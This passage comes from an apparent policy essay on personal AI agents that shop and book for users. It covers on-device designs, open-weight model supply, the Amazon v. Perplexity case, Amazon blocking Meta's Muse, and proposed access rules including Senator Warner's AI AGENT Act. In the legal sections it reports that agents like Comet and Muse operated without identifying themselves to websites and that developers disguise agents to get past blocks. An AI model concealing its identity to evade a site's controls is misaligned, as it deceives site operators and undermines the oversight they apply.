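Suppose a user misses a flight. The agent on her phone uses her calendar and records to work out when she must arrive and what she can afford. It sends travel services a short request with the route and the latest arrival time, without sharing her calendar. The services return several flights with the reasons for each. The phone agent discards those that conflict with her private constraints, asks her to confirm the best one and books it.

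Zhang and colleagues concede that a purely on-device agent is "insufficient", because the phone cannot hold every airline's current seats and prices. They also concede that whoever supplies the agent could become the next gatekeeper by choosing its default services. So they want users to be able to inspect the agent, overrule it and switch suppliers without losing their data. To win the platforms' cooperation, they propose that platforms open their booking systems in return for customers with well-specified requests and some system for sharing revenue. Sharing revenue is risky because if a seller's payments reach the agent's maker, the maker has a reason to favor that seller. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how to protect users from this.

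They describe a design but report no test of it, and Liu's results are discouraging for agents that run on phones. The four models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, roughly the size a phone can run, succeeded in only 10% to 23% of scenarios. The best model had 31 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 16 gigabytes of memory, which is feasible on a well-equipped computer but not on most phones. Liu did not test it in compressed form.

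Zhang and colleagues would check any irreversible action against the user's rules before the agent takes it, and this part of the design is still worth testing. Liu's experiment filtered what the agent saw, so it did not test how well a check on what the agent sends would work. An ordinary program could do this check, for example by holding back a passport number until the user approved its release, which would address the most common breach in the benchmark.

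### The supply of models and computing power

An advocate that is too large for the user's device needs a capable open-weight model and somewhere to run it. Open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 when Moonshot published the weights in November. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models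 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

For most errands, it hardly matters if an advocate's model is three to six months behind the best closed model. By Raschka's measure, an advocate running Kimi K3.1 Pro in December would be about as capable as one running the best closed model on sale in early September.

Size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Ergo has 1.1 trillion, and its smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to the software directory TrustList. Both need data-center hardware. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September trailed the best closed model by three points on one widely used index. The best model that could run on a single server trailed by 10 points, and the best that could run on a single graphics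 chip trailed by 23. Keeping an agent on hardware that a person might own therefore means giving up far more capability than choosing an open model over a closed one does. Mozilla promotes open-source software and was one of Kapoor's affiliations when the 2025 paper appeared, but these figures are unfavorable to open models.

Large companies still make most of the leading models. The two best performers in Liu's benchmark came from Google and OpenAI, which are among the firms that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar warn about. Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest marketplaces, released Ergo on December 1 under its own license. Amazon (2026) presents the release as a way for customers to control their own AI, though it designed the model for business agents and software development. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear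 how easily customers could run Ergo at first, since Amazon had optimized it for its own chips. Chinese developers supply much of the rest. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

The best-documented publicly funded model is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with Switzerland's national supercomputing center. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check far more of it than they can of Kimi or Ergo. It comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a 2026 update added image understanding and improved its use of tools, both of which an agent needs. But Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived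 up to the hype?*, found that weaknesses on key tasks still kept it from being competitive, despite more than four million downloads.

Apertus also shows that public computing power can train a model, but running one for millions of people every day is a separate, continuing expense. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers access to Apertus and other public models such as EuroLLM and ALIA. Its partners include Intel and Amazon Web Services, so even this public service relies partly on help from a platform company.

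In 2025, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar complained that access to the most capable models depended on "the whims of Silicon Valley executives" and, for Chinese models, on the Communist Party's leaders. That worry is now less urgent because the maker of an advocate can choose among competing suppliers in several countries. Open weights also give some protection against price increases. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Its customers could look for another company to host the same weights, while customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models.

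Advocates still depend on future releases of open-weight models. Moonshot, Google and Amazon could each stop publishing weights, and Apertus is not yet good enough to replace their models. An advocate with an aging model could still shop for washing machines, but the people writing deceptive reviews and forms would have newer models to help them.

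## Personal agents reach the public and websites shut them out, 2025 to 2026

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar proposed a rule against blocking agents because they expected platforms to keep independent agents out. Websites, including Amazon, have since begun shutting agents out, but Amazon's best-known targets have been Perplexity, an AI search company, and Meta, itself a platform company.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

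Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to give the agent a user-agent string that would identify it to Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

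In public, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it, as Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reported. Amazon could have had both reasons for objecting to the agents.

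In court, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet's agent from the store. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The order was on hold during much of the appeal. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it.

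The appeals judges considered who accesses Amazon's computers when someone uses Comet. When a user tells Comet to find a product, the agent sends a screenshot of her browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Her browser carries them out and contacts Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that this means a person or company. It considered an agent a tool, however advanced. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help and that Perplexity does not access Amazon.

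The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, Perplexity's customers might be committing a crime by helping it hack Amazon. The court was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included a claim that the agent might not find customers the best price. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

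The court found that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so it did not decide whether a customer can authorize an agent that Amazon has forbidden. The ruling therefore falls far short of establishing a right to use an agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might change if an AI company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly.

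An agent advocate that works through a browser on its user's computer is therefore in a good legal position. One that browses from a rented private cloud, the other arrangement Kapoor and colleagues suggested, is at more legal risk. An advocate's maker could copy Comet by running a large model in a data center and leaving all contact with the shop to the user's browser. This would allow a larger model than a phone can hold, but it would also send pictures of the user's screen to the data center, which would need the same encryption as the private cloud.

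Websites still have other legal claims. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) mentions trespass, interference with business relationships, and the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Breach of contract may be the most useful. LinkedIn tried to use the hacking law to stop hiQ Labs from collecting data on public profiles and failed, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

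A website can also enforce its contract against its customers. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its user terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether this leaves Perplexity's users exposed. Amazon would probably rather not sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

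The ruling also did not order Amazon to let any agent in. Amazon can still use software that detects bots, limit how quickly a visitor requests pages, or refuse visitors that don't identify themselves.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Proof that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's would undercut the main reason for the August ruling.

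### Muse, Dots and another block

Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent, on September 8, 2026. Users instruct it in something like a text thread, and Meta designed it to work for longer and with more initiative than a chatbot. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, which may include people who tried it once and stopped, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

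OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, the same month for customers on its more expensive plans. It opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, so it can offer Dots to a large existing audience. Kapoor and colleagues expected this to be one of the advantages of platform agents.

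Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon said that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or who operated it. Customers who send Muse to Amazon now get a pop-up message that the agent is not authorized.

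Meta had said at Muse's launch that it kept passwords and payment methods in secure storage that the agent could not directly access. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes the two companies' accounts as partly contradictory, but both could be accurate, since Meta's systems can store a password without exposing it to the model. TechSpot also reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon made $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot, and customers who send an agent don't look at the ads.

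Amazon bases the block on its Conditions of Use. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon couldn't use its robots.txt file against Muse because Muse had no name to list there. Manic goes too far in also treating the hacking law as unavailable after the Perplexity ruling. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, not on the user's computer, so Amazon might have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

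### Who would benefit from a right of access

Amazon's block of Muse complicates the 2025 proposal because Muse is itself a platform agent. If a rule against blocking covered every agent, Amazon would have to admit Muse, and Meta could learn what its users buy there. If the rule covered only agent advocates, somebody would have to decide which agents qualify.

If Amazon blocks Muse, the woman with the broken washing machine has to search Amazon herself, among the sponsored listings, or use Amazon's own assistant. If Amazon lets Muse in, she can more easily compare Amazon's prices with other shops', but Meta learns about the purchase and may have its own reasons to prefer one seller. She might well be better off with Muse, but she would still have no agent that represents only her.

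There is still a good case for a general right of access. Meta is big enough to make deals with shops, as its joint standard with Walmart and Shopify shows. A small company that makes an agent advocate has much less to offer Amazon in return for access. If every agent needs the website's permission, platform agents are more likely to get it. But a general right of access would not make those agents loyal, so the law would have to address that separately.

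### The 2026 sequel

In July 2026, Kolt and Lazar took up the question of access with four new co-authors in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026). They cite the 2025 paper repeatedly and express the same concern about platform agents. One of the new co-authors, Matthew Boulos, works at Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco, and companies that build agents could gain from easier access to websites.

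Pattison and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to useful agents is no longer technical. Websites treat agents as malicious bots, and developers respond by disguising their agents. The head of product at X has threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access. Pattison and colleagues want a public debate about access before companies settle it privately, and they propose three principles for that debate.

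The first is delegation, which means that a user entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a browser, which a website shouldn't be able to choose for the user. One objection is that services can already stop customers from sharing accounts with other people. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit. That is true of the agent, but the company behind it may benefit a great deal. They do say that an agent would exceed its authority if it collected training data for its maker while doing a task for the user.

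For transparency, websites would disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could browse anonymously, her agent could show that it was authorized without naming her. According to Amazon, neither Comet nor Muse met this standard. But an agent that identifies itself is easier for a hostile website to block, so developers have little reason to be open unless websites also accept limits on blocking.

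Those limits come from the principle of proportional restriction. A website could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, using the least restrictive measure that works, and only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Acceptable reasons include preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting other people's privacy, but not protecting a competitive position. Pattison and colleagues would also allow websites to reserve some spaces for humans, such as support groups. They accept Wikipedia's decision in March 2026 to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent that had created and edited articles, because large numbers of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

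Under these principles, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself and handle passwords safely, but could not exclude it simply because Amazon preferred not to take part.

#### How regulators could act

Pattison and colleagues doubt that existing law can establish a general right of access. Courts have recently struck down major rules by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Antitrust law is also unpromising, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the FTC start with secret blocking, because a company that sells a subscription while quietly slowing or blocking the subscriber's agent may be deceiving the subscriber. They suggest that legislatures then require disclosure and common credentials for agents, and perhaps limit blanket blocking.

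The deception argument would do little to stop Amazon from blocking Muse, because Amazon does so openly. Pattison and colleagues also suggest that blocking could count as an unfair practice if it causes customers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid. But shoppers can go to Amazon's website themselves, so such harm would be hard to prove. A right of access for agents would probably need a new law.

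#### Server load and lost advertising

Website operators have practical reasons to dislike agents. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human. Pattison and colleagues reply that most of the load comes from programs that collect training data, which their principles would not protect. At their 2025 peak, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users, according to data from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. That comparison predates Muse and Dots, so it may no longer hold. The principles also allow limits and charges based on cost, which is a better answer to the platforms' complaint.

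Pattison and colleagues' answer on advertising is weaker. They argue that the law lets people use ad blockers, so lost ad revenue may not justify banning agents that have the same effect. But the right to block ads doesn't oblige websites to serve people who block them, and the delegation principle would create that duty. They also expect publishers to earn money from licenses and small payments by agents. They say that proportional restriction could protect publishers whose revenue falls too quickly, but they don't explain when lost ad revenue would justify a restriction.

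Losing ads threatens a shop like Amazon less than it threatens a newspaper, because Amazon also earns money when an agent buys something and could raise its fees to sellers. A newspaper that depends on ads may earn nothing from an agent's visit.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29. It would create much of what Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar called for in 2025, though it also grew out of a bill Warner has introduced since 2019 on switching between online services. Pattison and colleagues describe their work as very close to the draft.

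The draft covers online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Each would have to let users appoint an agent to shop, post or manage settings "on the same terms as a user". A service that gave its own agent special access would have to offer competitors equivalent access. A service could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

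Agents would have duties in return. Their providers, including anyone running an agent for herself, would have to register with the FTC. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense or act against her reasonable expectations. It could not use her data for advertising or profiling, and it would have to keep records she could inspect. No contract could waive these duties, which addresses the worry that companies would use their terms of service to escape them.

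This deals with the Muse problem by regulating how an agent behaves instead of who owns it. Meta could register Muse and gain access to Amazon, but it could not use what it learned there to target ads, which would remove one of the main reasons to fear platform agents. The draft is less clear about commissions from sellers. A commission would break the rule if it left the user worse off, but that could be hard to prove when, say, two washing machines are about equally good.

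The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill would give agents a separate way to access each platform but doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Comet does. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as booking a much more expensive hotel than its user expected.

Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.

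### Whether the right should have conditions

Before today's agents existed, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger argued in his book *World After Capital* that people should have a right to be represented by a bot, because otherwise companies have all the computing power on their side.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model to ask whether such a right should have conditions. In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest time or money before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can block agents at will, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a share.

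Suppose a developer must spend $100,000 to make its agent work well on one marketplace, and the agent would then earn $150,000. Once the developer has spent the money, the marketplace demands half the revenue and threatens to block the agent if the developer refuses. The developer would be left with $75,000, which is less than it spent. A developer that expects this won't build the agent, even though the agent would have earned $50,000 more than it cost.

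Giving users an unconditional right to delegate would reduce this problem, but Zhang and Xu argue that agent providers would then spend too little on preventing their agents from overloading websites or leaking other people's data, because the providers would not bear all the harm. Zhang and Xu favor a right that applies only to agents that meet verifiable standards in areas such as security, data use and record keeping, with platforms still free to exclude the rest.

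They do not claim that this is best everywhere. The case for delegation is stronger where users and developers contribute most of the value, and weaker where an agent could expose other people's private information, as on a social network. Their simulations show that certification can do better than the alternatives under parameter values they chose, but they do not estimate the gains in any real market.

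Their standards also mostly protect the platform and third parties. An agent could use little data, keep good records and still recommend the washing machine whose maker pays for advertising. Warner's bill, which adds duties owed to the user, is closer to what Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar had in mind.
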